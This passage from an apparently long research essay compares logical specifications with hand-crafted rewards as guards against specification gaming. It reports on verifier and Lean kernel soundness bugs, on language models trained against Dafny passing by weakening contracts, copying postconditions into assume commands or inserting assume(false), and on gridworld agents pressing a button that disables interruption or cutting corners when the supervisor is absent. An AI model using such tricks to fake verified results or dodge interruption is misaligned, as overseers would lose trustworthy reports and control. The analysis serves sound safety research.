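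Symbolic Software claims that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. The specification is plainly wrong, but the claim is true for only four of those values. For d = 11, the two disagree on only about 31% of inputs, and both map 0 to 0.

The library's running code used the correct formula, so comparing it with the specification should have revealed the error, but the build settings made the verifier accept this part of the proof without checking it. This comparison could not have revealed the error in IronFleet's specification, which was too weak to contradict anything.

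### Faults in the checker

Unchecked proofs also hid the third error in ML-KEM. The proof included the false statement that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, only returns numbers that fit in a single bit. By default, the build settings accepted slow proofs like this one without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that changed the setting. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change to it, which is hard to reconcile with the settings that Symbolic Software describes.

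IronFleet's tools could approve a program that was certain to be wrong. The build software read only the first line of the verifier's report, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover included with IronFleet did crash, because some of its libraries were for a different type of processor. Both faults were outside the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

Lean's designers try to guard against such errors by leaving the final check of each proof to a small program, the kernel, and by encouraging others to write independent versions of it. Even so, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in July 2026 that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers argue in the release notes that this bug gave attackers no new abilities, because a program able to exploit it could already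 get a false proof past Lean by simpler means. The recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs still worked.

The second bug got past that procedure too. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on a discussion site, quotes the developers' account of it. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic, but it worked only because of the bug. The developers released a fix for review within an hour of the report. According to the developers, an independent kernel called nanoda did not share the fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Using two checkers is therefore safer than using one, but the added protection is weaker against someone who is trying to fool both.

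In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a few lines of code that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. For one unusual input, a text-handling function gave different results in Lean's logic and in compiled code, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the proof's axioms shows when this option has been used. The maintainers fixed the underlying memory problem in about three hours and the mismatch in five days.

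### Verified code and comparable unverified code

A long list of faults in verified software can mislead, because ordinary software has many faults too. Compilers offer the cleanest comparison, since Yang and colleagues gave them all the same kind of test. In every compiler except CompCert, they found errors in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's developers had verified those stages. After the repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong results from the version of CompCert under development.

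The random test programs left out some language features, such as floating-point numbers, text strings and recursion, so CompCert could still have had errors in handling those. But the other compilers failed on programs that also lacked these features.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. They also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems, and 12 concerned protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users.

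Jones (2017), in a mailing-list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that unverified systems are the wrong comparison. He would ask which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. This is a good objection, because a team that spent years on a proof might have found the same bugs through years of testing. The objection applies equally to comparisons between formulas and rewards. If a designer spends a week on a formula and an afternoon on a reward, a better result from the formula may only reflect the extra time.

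### Programmers and optimisers

Much of the success of verified software depends on how programmers work, so a formal specification may not be as useful to a learning agent as it is to a programmer.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component violates a property its developers meant to prove only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier fails to rule it out. Suppose a programmer gets 80% of modules right, and the specification fails to rule out 10% of the faulty ones. Then 82% of modules pass verification, and only about 2.4% of those are faulty.

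Now suppose a search program tries candidate modules at random and keeps the first one that passes. If one candidate in 1,000 does the job, and one in 100 satisfies the same specification without doing the job, the search ends with a faulty module 10 times out of 11. The search relies on the specification alone, whereas the programmer was also trying to do the job and used the specification as a second check.

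In both IronFleet and libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, the code did the right thing where the specification was flawed. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests although its specification did not require this, and libcrux's code restored numbers correctly although its specification was wrong. An optimiser rewarded for satisfying IronFleet's specification would have no reason to discard duplicates, and one rewarded for satisfying the ML-KEM specification would learn to turn 0 into 832.

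Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that works more like an optimiser. It makes random changes to a program, such as deleting a statement, and checks whether the result still passes verification. They applied it to three of IronFleet's functions to see how many attempts it would need to switch off the check for duplicates. On average, it needed 18 for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. These are small numbers for a learning agent, which may practise for millions of steps. However, the tool had an easier job than an agent would, because the researchers already knew about the gap and pointed the tool at the relevant code.

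Deliberate searches also uncovered the Wi-Fi attack and the faults in Lean, some of them in widely used systems that experts had examined for years. Fonseca and colleagues say that the correctness of verification tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary. Reinforcement learning can produce similar pressure without hostile intent, such as when a language model is rewarded for code that passes a verifier. The bug counts from ordinary programmers may therefore understate the risk for trained agents.

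Some of the evidence suggests that agents would not exploit many of these faults. Of the 11 bugs in the shim layers, 9 made servers crash or hang, and an agent would usually gain nothing from a crash. Many of the other faults need a rare or hostile input that an agent might never produce.

The verified properties themselves held up well in testing. The 105.8 million tests of lean-zip found no memory errors in its application code, and the tests of CompCert found no errors in its verified middle stages. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, there is no violation for an optimiser to find.

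These successes involved properties that are unusually easy to state completely. A program should never read or write memory outside its own data, and a compiled program should behave as its source code does. The second requirement covers most of what users want from a compiler. An office owner's requirements for a cleaning robot can't be stated as briefly, so the record of verified compilers is a better guide to how well a formula works for a narrow safety rule than for the whole cleaning task.

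A trained robot usually has no proof that it satisfies its formal specification. It can therefore fail either because the specification is incomplete or because the robot doesn't always satisfy it. Only the first kind of failure applies to CompCert's verified stages.

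## Language models trained against program verifiers

Researchers now use program verifiers to train language models as well as to check finished software. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and training rewards answers the verifier accepts. Unlike a human programmer, a model trained this way earns no extra reward for doing more than the specification requires.

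### How a verdict becomes a reward

Much of this work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program's specification is its contract. Lines beginning with *requires* are preconditions, which limit the inputs the program has to handle. Lines beginning with *ensures* are postconditions, which describe what must be true of the output. The verifier often also needs proof annotations, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.

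In the simplest arrangement, the contract is fixed and the model writes everything else. The model receives a sparse reward, given only when the verifier accepts its answer. The training algorithm samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained an open model with 7 billion parameters against the Dafny verifier. The training used 618 programming problems, each with an English description, a Dafny contract and an empty space for the program. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the contract or used certain commands that tell Dafny to skip the proof.

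On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. The thesis summarises this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these percentages include the partial credit for programs that compiled without verifying. If every program that failed to verify still compiled, a score of 0.581 would mean 53.4% verified. The score of 0.022 could have come entirely from partial credit.

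### Specification hacking

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems, which the training software had recorded at each checkpoint. The answers had become short and repetitive. For a problem about packing cowbells, the contract and the model's program were as follows, leaving out the types and the precondition:

```
method solve(n, k, L) returns (result)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
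}
```

The proof is valid, because 0 is never negative. But the program ignores its inputs, so it doesn't solve the packing problem.

In another problem, the program had to compute a farm's remaining area. The contract required the result to equal *RemainingFarmArea(a, b)*, a helper function that the prompt defined as ab − a − b + 1. The model's program called this function and returned its value.

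Tan calls both cases "specification hacking", but only the cowbell program is useless. The farm program returns the right area for every valid farm, so someone who wanted a working program would accept it. It is a problem for Tan because he wanted the model to learn to write algorithms, and copying a formula from the prompt doesn't teach it that.

He also saw signs that the model was settling on templates that compiled but didn't verify. That problem comes from the 0.1 reward for compiling, not from the contracts.

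Five problems are enough to show that the hacking happened, but too few to show how often it happens. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of accepted programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden command. The cowbell program did neither, so it would count as an honest success under this measure.

### After the weak problems were removed

For his next experiments, Tan used a larger set of 2,334 Dafny problems. He had Claude Opus 4.5 score each one for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the English description, and for how much of the solution the contract revealed. He kept 1,149 problems, including only 29% of those from APPS, the source of the first experiment's problems, compared with 58% of the rest. The filter also removed easy problems, so these percentages don't show how many contracts were faulty.

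Tan trained the 7-billion-parameter model again on the filtered problems. He also trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts.

| Run | Score on held-out problems | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original problems | Average reward, one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| 7B model, filtered problems | Average reward, one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
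| 30B model, filtered problems | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The thesis's abstract says that multi-turn training improved the pass rate on the filtered problems from 9.7% to 31.1%. These are the final scores of two different models, with different numbers of attempts and different ways of scoring. They are not comparable with the rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is one model's improvement on one set of problems. The larger model itself improved from 5.4% to 31.1%.

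Tan acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the error messages. The messages may have helped little with repairs, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt. When a first attempt failed during training, the model often responded with an empty or nearly empty program.

The filtered problems were harder and came from more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format, so the fall from 58.1% to 24.7% doesn't measure hacking either.

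Filtering also gave the model less to learn from. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none is above average, so the group teaches the model nothing. Tan notes that when each of K answers verifies independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

With K set to 8, as in the first experiment, about 8% of groups are mixed for a demanding contract that the model satisfies 1% of the time, compared with 83% for a weak contract that it satisfies 20% of the time. When a dataset contains both kinds of contract, most of the early learning therefore comes from the weak ones.

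### Changing the contract or assuming the proof

If a model can edit the whole file, it can also weaken the contract or tell the verifier to assume what it should prove. Models do this even without verifier-based training. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model copying the postcondition into an *assume* command, which the verifier accepts without proof. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only annotations changed the starting value of a loop. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the source of Tan's problems, checks answers for several such tricks, including replacing a postcondition with *ensures true*.

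Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) observed one of these tricks spreading in *AlphaVerus*, a system that translates Dafny programs, including their contracts, into a verified form of Rust. The system used its successful translations as examples for later rounds, without retraining the model. When they removed the stage that screened the translations, one program containing *assume(false)* got into the examples. This command makes any program verify, and the model was soon using it in every translation. After they banned it, the model produced trivial contracts and exploited rarer features of the language, such as one that permits infinite loops.

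Their screening stage includes an "exploit model", which tries to satisfy each new contract with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If the model succeeds, the system discards the translation. A check like this could have caught the cowbell contract before training.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, set their rewards so that tampering scores worse than an honest failure:

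| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the original contract | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the contract was changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes something it should prove | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues give an incomplete proof credit for each part the verifier accepts. They fix the list of parts before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy things to prove. On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this training raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%.

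These safeguards keep the model from altering the contract, but they don't improve a contract that was already weak. The cowbell program would get the highest possible score because its contract is unchanged and its proof is genuine.

### Models that write the contract

Some researchers train models on the reverse task of writing a contract for an existing program. The verifier alone is a poor reward for this task, because every program satisfies the trivial contract *ensures true*.

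In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model for writing contracts that compiled and verified. The share that verified rose considerably, but the contracts kept getting weaker because the model left out clauses that were hard to prove. Moya and colleagues later analysed this kind of decline theoretically.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for matching or beating a reference contract. The new contract must accept every input that the reference accepts, and its postcondition must imply the reference's. The added reward stopped the decline in quality, although slightly fewer contracts passed verification.

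However, the reference can itself be weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference contract requires only that the name be in the list if the program returns true, so it allows a program that always returns false. A model trained on the reference-based reward added the requirement that the program return true if the name is first in the list. This was already stronger than the reference, so covering the other positions would not have increased the reward.

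SpecRL instead tests each contract on wrong outputs. It runs the program on an input and changes the output. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and SpecRL might change this to 100. A contract that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element accepts 100, but one that also requires the result to be in the list rejects it. In the name-search example, the reference contract rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs, the contract from the reference-based reward rejected 5, and SpecRL's rejected all 8.

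The reward has four parts: 0.05 for an answer in a readable format, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the contract rejects. On this scale, *ensures true* would earn 0.50 without rejecting anything, while a serious contract that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to trivial contracts and to answers that use *assume* or change the program.

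They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 long programs that it had not trained on. With one attempt per program, its contracts rejected 18.2% of the wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 24.3% after training with SpecRL, and 17.6% after training with the reference-based reward. SpecRL also nearly doubled the share of contracts that verified, to 10.4%. It trains directly on rejecting wrong outputs, so it has an advantage on that measure, but it also did better on Yan and colleagues' measure, producing contracts at least as strong as the reference 5.9% of the time, against 3.0% for the reference-based reward.

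Huang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters with parts of the reward removed. The rejection rate was 22.2% with the full reward, 19.1% without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, and 29.4% without the reward for verifying. In the last case, fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. A contract can reject every wrong output by rejecting all outputs, including the right one, and only the verifier penalises that. These experiments kept the rule that gives zero reward to trivial contracts and assumptions, so they don't show how much that rule contributes.

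Even a perfect SpecRL contract would describe only what the program does. If the program has a bug, the contract will describe the bug.

### Whether the verifier failed

Supporters of formal specifications can fairly say that the verifier worked correctly in Tan's experiment. The cowbell program met its contract, but one line of the contract was too weak, as anyone who knew the task could see. After finding the two kinds of faulty contract, Tan could describe them and filter them out.

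But he found them only after the model had exploited them, in a run that made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. The contracts came from a benchmark whose makers had already screened the models' answers for cheating. His filter also relied on another language model to judge whether a contract matched its English description, and it still let through some contracts that gave away part of the solution. He doesn't estimate how much hacking remained after filtering.

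Software can reliably detect a changed contract by comparing it with the original, and it can search for known commands that skip a proof. It is less reliable at detecting an unchanged contract that is too weak. The exploit model can find some weak contracts, but a trivial program is sometimes the right answer, and a contract can be too weak even when no trivial program satisfies it.

Training could also reward a model for exploiting a bug in the proof checker itself, which a perfect contract would not prevent.

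### Verifiers and unit tests

The usual alternative to a verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct answers. These tests can miss errors on other inputs, and they may not check how the program gets its answers. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level code for graphics processors but passed the tests by calling an existing library instead.

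Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and there are three tests. A program that stores the three expected answers passes every test, but a verifier with a complete contract rejects it. If the contract requires only a non-negative result, the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even though that program fails a test on [5, 3, 7].

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verified programs fail such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the contracts, programs and proofs without any extra training, and each program also had to pass the example tests in its problem description. Still, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't prove the contract was at fault. A model trained to satisfy the verifier might fail more often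 than one without that incentive.

They also show that a high verification rate can mean little. When they reproduced an earlier system that used Dafny, the verifier accepted 99.1% of its answers to a standard set of programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program would finish. This wasn't gaming, because the example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either.

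None of these results shows whether verifiers or tests lead to less gaming. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on the same problems with each reward, then check the accepted programs with a third method. Ma and colleagues mainly compare their approach with a pass-or-fail verifier reward and with training on example proofs.

However, they report one result that doesn't depend on the verifier. In some tasks, the model also had to fix a problem in a real software project, and its fix had to pass the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. The share of problems it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, so the gains weren't limited to satisfying the verifier.

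A designer can also reward a program only if it both verifies and passes tests the model hasn't seen. The cowbell program would fail any test whose right answer isn't 0.

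## Direct comparisons of logical and hand-crafted rewards

In a direct comparison, researchers train the same kind of agent on the same task twice, once with a reward computed from a logical formula and once with a hand-crafted reward. They have done this with robot arms, standard control exercises and gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves from cell to cell. Most were studying which reward helps an agent learn, so only some of their results are relevant to specification gaming.

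### Two simulated tasks and a toaster

Li, Vasile and Belta compared three kinds of reward on their two simulated robot-arm tasks. The easier task was to reach a goal, and the harder one was to visit three goals in a fixed order. One reward was based on the robustness of a formula, another gave fixed scores for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the third was continuous and based on distances. They ran each version with four random seeds.

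For the easier task, the continuous reward was

−c₁ × (distance to goal) + c₂ × (sum of distances to the two obstacles)

Some values of c₁ and c₂ would make this reward easy to exploit. If the arm moves one unit further from the goal and from both obstacles, it loses c₁ and gains 2c₂. When c₂ is more than half of c₁, the arm can get more reward by stretching away from the goal and the obstacles than by reaching the goal. Li, Vasile and Belta would have discarded such values, because they searched over a grid of coefficients and reported only the best result.

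After that search, the continuous reward did about as well as the formula on the easier task. On the harder task, the formula did considerably better than both alternatives. The agents trained on fixed points learned nothing useful there because they rarely earned any points.

The same researchers then trained a real robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot with its gripper closed, and keep the gripper open afterwards. The hand-crafted reward combined terms for the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the position of the gripper, with weights the researchers tuned by hand. They tested each policy in ten trials. The policy trained on the formula succeeded every time. The other failed because the robot had not learned when to open its gripper.

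This is a good practical result for logical rewards, but the robot with the hand-tuned reward failed to learn the task rather than gaming the reward. The trials also tested only one trained policy for each reward, and a policy that works 75% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

The formula also had a gap. It refers only to the arm and the gripper, so a robot could satisfy it with an empty gripper. This caused no problem here because the gripper already held the bread.

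### Scoring every policy by the formula

For the simulated tasks, Li, Vasile and Belta scored every policy by the formula's robustness, including policies trained on other rewards. They reasoned that reward totals on different scales are not comparable, and that positive robustness guarantees that a run satisfies the formula. But this scoring is circular, because one group of agents was trained on the same measure used to judge all of them.

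Suppose two policies complete the easier task on every run, with the obstacles far away. The first learned from robustness and stops 0.05 units from the centre of the goal. The second learned from fixed points and stops 0.18 units away, because it earns 5 points anywhere within 0.2 units of the centre. Their robustness scores are 0.15 and 0.02, respectively, so the first policy appears more than seven times better, although both always complete the task.

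Counting the runs that satisfy the formula would remove this bias, but runs that gamed the formula would still count as successes. In the harder task, the overly strict clause against revisiting goals also distorts the scores. An agent trained on the formula can learn to rush through each goal, but a hand-crafted reward gives no incentive to rush, so an agent trained on it is penalized for an ordinary visit.

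In 2017, Li, Ma and Belta cited the arm experiment as evidence that robustness outperforms hand-designed rewards. Their own experiments on a simulated car compared only logic-based methods and again scored them by robustness, so they add no independent evidence for that claim.

### Twelve tasks with a hidden score

Adalat and Belardinelli avoided some of this circularity. For each of 12 standard tasks, they defined a completion score between 0% and 100%, which they calculated at the end of each run and hid from the agent. They compared a hand-crafted reward with two rewards based on formulas. The Boolean reward depends on whether the run satisfies the formula, and the quantitative reward depends on how well it does so.

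The hand-crafted reward had the highest average completion score in nine of the 12 tasks. The table lists the three exceptions (Mountain Car, Frozen Lake and Sokoban) and five of the other nine.

| Task | Hand-crafted | Boolean formula | Quantitative formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| CartPole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
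| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

On CartPole, the hand-crafted reward did better than the formulas, even though the score should have favoured the formulas because it averages their own two labels, for balance and goal position. Adalat and Belardinelli had first extended the hand-crafted reward to include the goal position.

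These scores don't show that formulas lead to more gaming. They are averages over all training runs, so slow learning lowers them. An agent that masters a task after 100 of 1,000 runs would score about 90%, and one that needs 300 runs would score about 70%, even if both ended up equally good. Some of the hand-crafted rewards also used information about the environment that the formulas did not. Adalat and Belardinelli were interested in learning, and their criticisms of earlier work are also about learning. For example, they object to a formula-based reward by Balakrishnan and Deshmukh because it assumes a bounded time window and its labels have no common scale.

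Two of the tasks, Island Navigation and Sokoban, offer a hint about gaming. Both come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017 to expose unsafe behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) explains how their rewards differ. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and the reward already matches what the designers want. The agent in Sokoban has to push a box, but its reward ignores whether it could undo the push.

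The hand-crafted reward outperformed the logical reward by 20 percentage points in Island Navigation, where it measures the task faithfully, and trailed it by 3 in Sokoban, where it leaves something out. We would expect this pattern if formulas reduce gaming. But a 3-point difference in one environment is weak evidence, and a formula could produce it just by including a clause about the box.

### Formula-based rewards with loopholes

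A reward based on a formula can also be the one with the loophole. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing the end of a two-part pendulum up to a target height. At each step, Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative reward is 50 times the greatest height so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus up to 10 for speed, minus 1. Reaching a height of 1 ends the run.

Excluding the speed bonus, an agent whose pendulum has reached a height of 0.9 with 100 steps left earns 44 points at each remaining step, or 4,400 in total, if the pendulum never goes higher. If the pendulum reaches the target on the next step, the agent earns 49 points, again excluding the bonus, and the run ends. The published averages don't show whether the trained agent exploited this loophole. The Boolean reward doesn't have it, but the agent trained on that reward rarely completed the task.

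Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, work through a similar problem. An agent in a gridworld has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, and avoid a yellow one. The reward is 1 for each step forward in the task, so each of the two flags earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, they compare a route that collects the blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time with a route that collects both flags, at steps 16 and 20:

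Unfinished route: 0.9⁹ = 0.39

Complete route: 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34

The unfinished route scores higher than the complete one. Kwon and colleagues then add a small penalty for every step without progress. A third route now scores highest, in which the agent walks straight to the forbidden yellow flag, because reaching it ends the run and stops the penalties. That route scores −0.69, against −1.15 for the unfinished route and −1.33 for the complete one.

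Hand-crafted rewards can have the same effect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models on Island Navigation, the models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced this error because shorter runs incur fewer step penalties.

Kwon and colleagues repair their reward during training. If the agent completes the task too rarely, their software raises the reward for the part it hasn't reached. In the flag example, this raises the value of the second flag from 1 to 101, so the complete route becomes the best one. But like AutoSpec, the software can't add a clause that is missing from the formula.

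Comparisons between "logical" and "hand-crafted" rewards therefore depend heavily on how the researchers converted the formula.

### A button that disables interruption

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* contains the comparison most relevant to gaming. Bacchiani took other researchers' published environments, kept their original ("native") rewards and wrote a formula for each environment. He then trained agents on the native reward and on the same sparse and shaped rewards as on the frozen lake. The table shows how many training runs succeeded.

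| Environment | Measure of success | Native reward | Sparse acceptance | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Interruptibility | Agent leaves the button alone | 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Absent Supervisor | Policy always satisfies the formula | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | Policy always satisfies the formula | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Shielding, 9×9 grid | Agent learns a satisfying policy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
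| Shielding, 15×9 grid | Agent learns a satisfying policy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

In Safe Interruptibility, the agent has to reach a goal but may be interrupted on the way. Pressing a button disables the interruption, and the designers want the agent to leave it alone. Agents trained on the native reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. Agents trained on either formula-based reward never did. The formula was

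F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed

This is a real difference in gaming, but the formula's second clause refers specifically to the loophole, and without that clause the formula would have the same fault as the native reward. An agent that doesn't press the button is interrupted on half of its runs and can reach the goal only on the rest. An agent that presses it could reach the goal every time, so training on F goal alone would favour pressing.

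A designer who knows about the button can also fix a hand-crafted reward by adding a penalty for pressing it. If the goal is worth 1 point, any penalty above 0.5 makes pressing the button the worse choice. The experiment therefore shows that agents will respect a prohibition once someone has written it down, but not that a designer who works in logic is more likely to think of the button.

Running more seeds would not help answer that question, because the comparison covers only one formula and one native reward, each used in 50 runs. The environment's purpose was also public when Bacchiani wrote the formula.

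### Equal scores for different failures

In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points, but only if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in either case. Agents trained on either the native reward or the sparse acceptance reward all had a satisfaction probability of 0.5, but agents trained with shaping all reached 1.

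The two groups with equal scores probably failed for different reasons. An agent that takes the short route whenever the supervisor is away is gaming, because it gains native reward by doing so. Çağatan and Zhao saw language models do this in the same environment. The sparse reward is zero for a run that violates the formula, so agents trained on it missed half of the available reward, which means they had failed to learn the task rather than found a loophole.

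The formula also leaves something out:

F goal ∧ G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment)

The formula restricts the agent only while the supervisor is away. An agent trained on it no longer loses points for crossing the tile under supervision, so it could take the short route whenever the supervisor is present and still satisfy the formula on every run. Bacchiani scored the policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, which would be 1 whether or not the agents took the short route under supervision.

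### Differences due to learning

In Whisky-and-Gold, drinking a flask of whisky on the way to the gold makes all the agent's later actions unreliable. All the agents trained on the formula reliably avoided the whisky, but only 27 of the 50 trained on the native reward did. The difference disappeared when the native-reward agents trained for longer. In the main comparison, they had at most 10,000 training runs, while agents with the sparse reward could have up to 50,000. The native reward was slower to learn from, but the best policy under it also avoids the whisky, so no agent gained by gaming it.

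The two shielding benchmarks come from research in which a monitor blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The agent has to visit coloured cells in order without hitting a wall, while dealing with bombs on the smaller grid and a moving enemy on the larger one. Agents trained with shaping learned the task within 3,000 runs. Agents trained on the native reward had not learned it after up to a million runs, and those trained on the sparse acceptance reward had not after up to two million.

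The sparse and shaped rewards come from the same formula and have the same best policies. The success on these grids therefore comes from shaping, which designers can also add to hand-crafted rewards. Bacchiani did not test a shaped version of the native reward. The agents trained on the sparse reward never gamed the formula either, because they never satisfied it.

A fourth result is harder to interpret. In a simulated water tank, a controller has to keep the water between two levels without switching modes too often. The policy that earns the most native reward sometimes violates Bacchiani's formula. This policy is gaming the native reward if the formula better describes what the tank's designers wanted, but if the native reward does, the formula is too strict. Scoring the policies by the formula assumes that the formula is the better description.

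### Observed and hidden rewards

Çağatan and Zhao show how to measure gaming separately from success in training, though they did not test any formulas. They converted the safety gridworlds to text so that language models could act in them. In the environments designed to test specifications, they recorded both the reward the agent observes and a hidden reward for what the designers want.

Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on the observed reward. Before training, they scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no gap comparable to the one that appeared after training. The Boat Race environment gives points for crossing arrow tiles on a track, and its designers want the agent to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single tile, which raised their observed reward to about 22, but their hidden reward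 ended near 0 out of a possible 50.

In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The larger model did more of what the designers wanted, but the gap between its observed and hidden rewards was still about 15 points.

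A formula for Boat Race could easily have the same flaw as the reward. Someone might write GF arrow, which requires the boat to keep reaching an arrow tile, but the boat can satisfy this by moving back and forth. A formula that required the boat to pass the tiles in order around the track would rule this out. A fair comparison therefore depends on what people write before they have seen this failure.

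Çağatan and Zhao also tested the effect of telling a model the goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 when its instructions mentioned laps, but a related model that reasons at greater length scored 48 without being told the goal.

A hidden reward can also be misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, the same reasoning model had a high hidden reward because it did not resist interruption, but it walked into the interruption tile only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

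### Requirements for a fair test

None of these experiments compares how often people leave loopholes in formulas and in rewards. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people to write the specifications, as well as train agents. They could give every writer the same plain-English task description and the same simulator, then randomly assign each one to write either a formula or a reward. The writers must not know how earlier agents have exploited the environment.

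Other people should decide beforehand how to judge the results, and should watch a sample of the recorded runs. They should measure success using information separate from the agent's observations. In Tomato Watering, another of the safety gridworlds, the agent can alter its observations so that every tomato looks watered. A score based on those observations would count this as a success.

A fair comparison would give formula writers and reward writers the same working time, labels and number of practice training runs, and would let both groups use shaping. Formula writers could spend their time inspecting the runs that a formula accepts, and reward writers could spend theirs adjusting weights. A useful third group would write ordinary code that gives a single reward at the end of a run. If this group did as well as the formula writers, the benefit would come from the single reward, and logic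 would have added little.

The sample size is the number of authors. If agents can exploit 60% of the rewards and 30% of the formulas, the researchers would need about 40 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers should also test each objective under increasing optimization pressure. They could train agents of several sizes for increasingly long periods, recording both the training objective and the independent measure throughout. A formula that seems safe after 1,000 runs may contain an exploit that agents find only after a million.

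Gaming also has to mean the same thing in both groups. Unlike formulas, hand-crafted rewards have no pass mark, but researchers could use the reward a person earns by doing the task properly. A run that earns at least that much but fails the independent check would then count as gaming.

Comparisons should report how often agents do the task as well as how often they game it. Suppose agents trained on formulas do the task on 5% of runs and game it on 2%, while agents trained on hand-crafted rewards do it on 80% and game it on 10%. The formulas lead to less gaming overall, but 29% of the runs that appear successful are gamed, compared with 11% for the hand-crafted rewards.

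## How well people can check a formula against their intention

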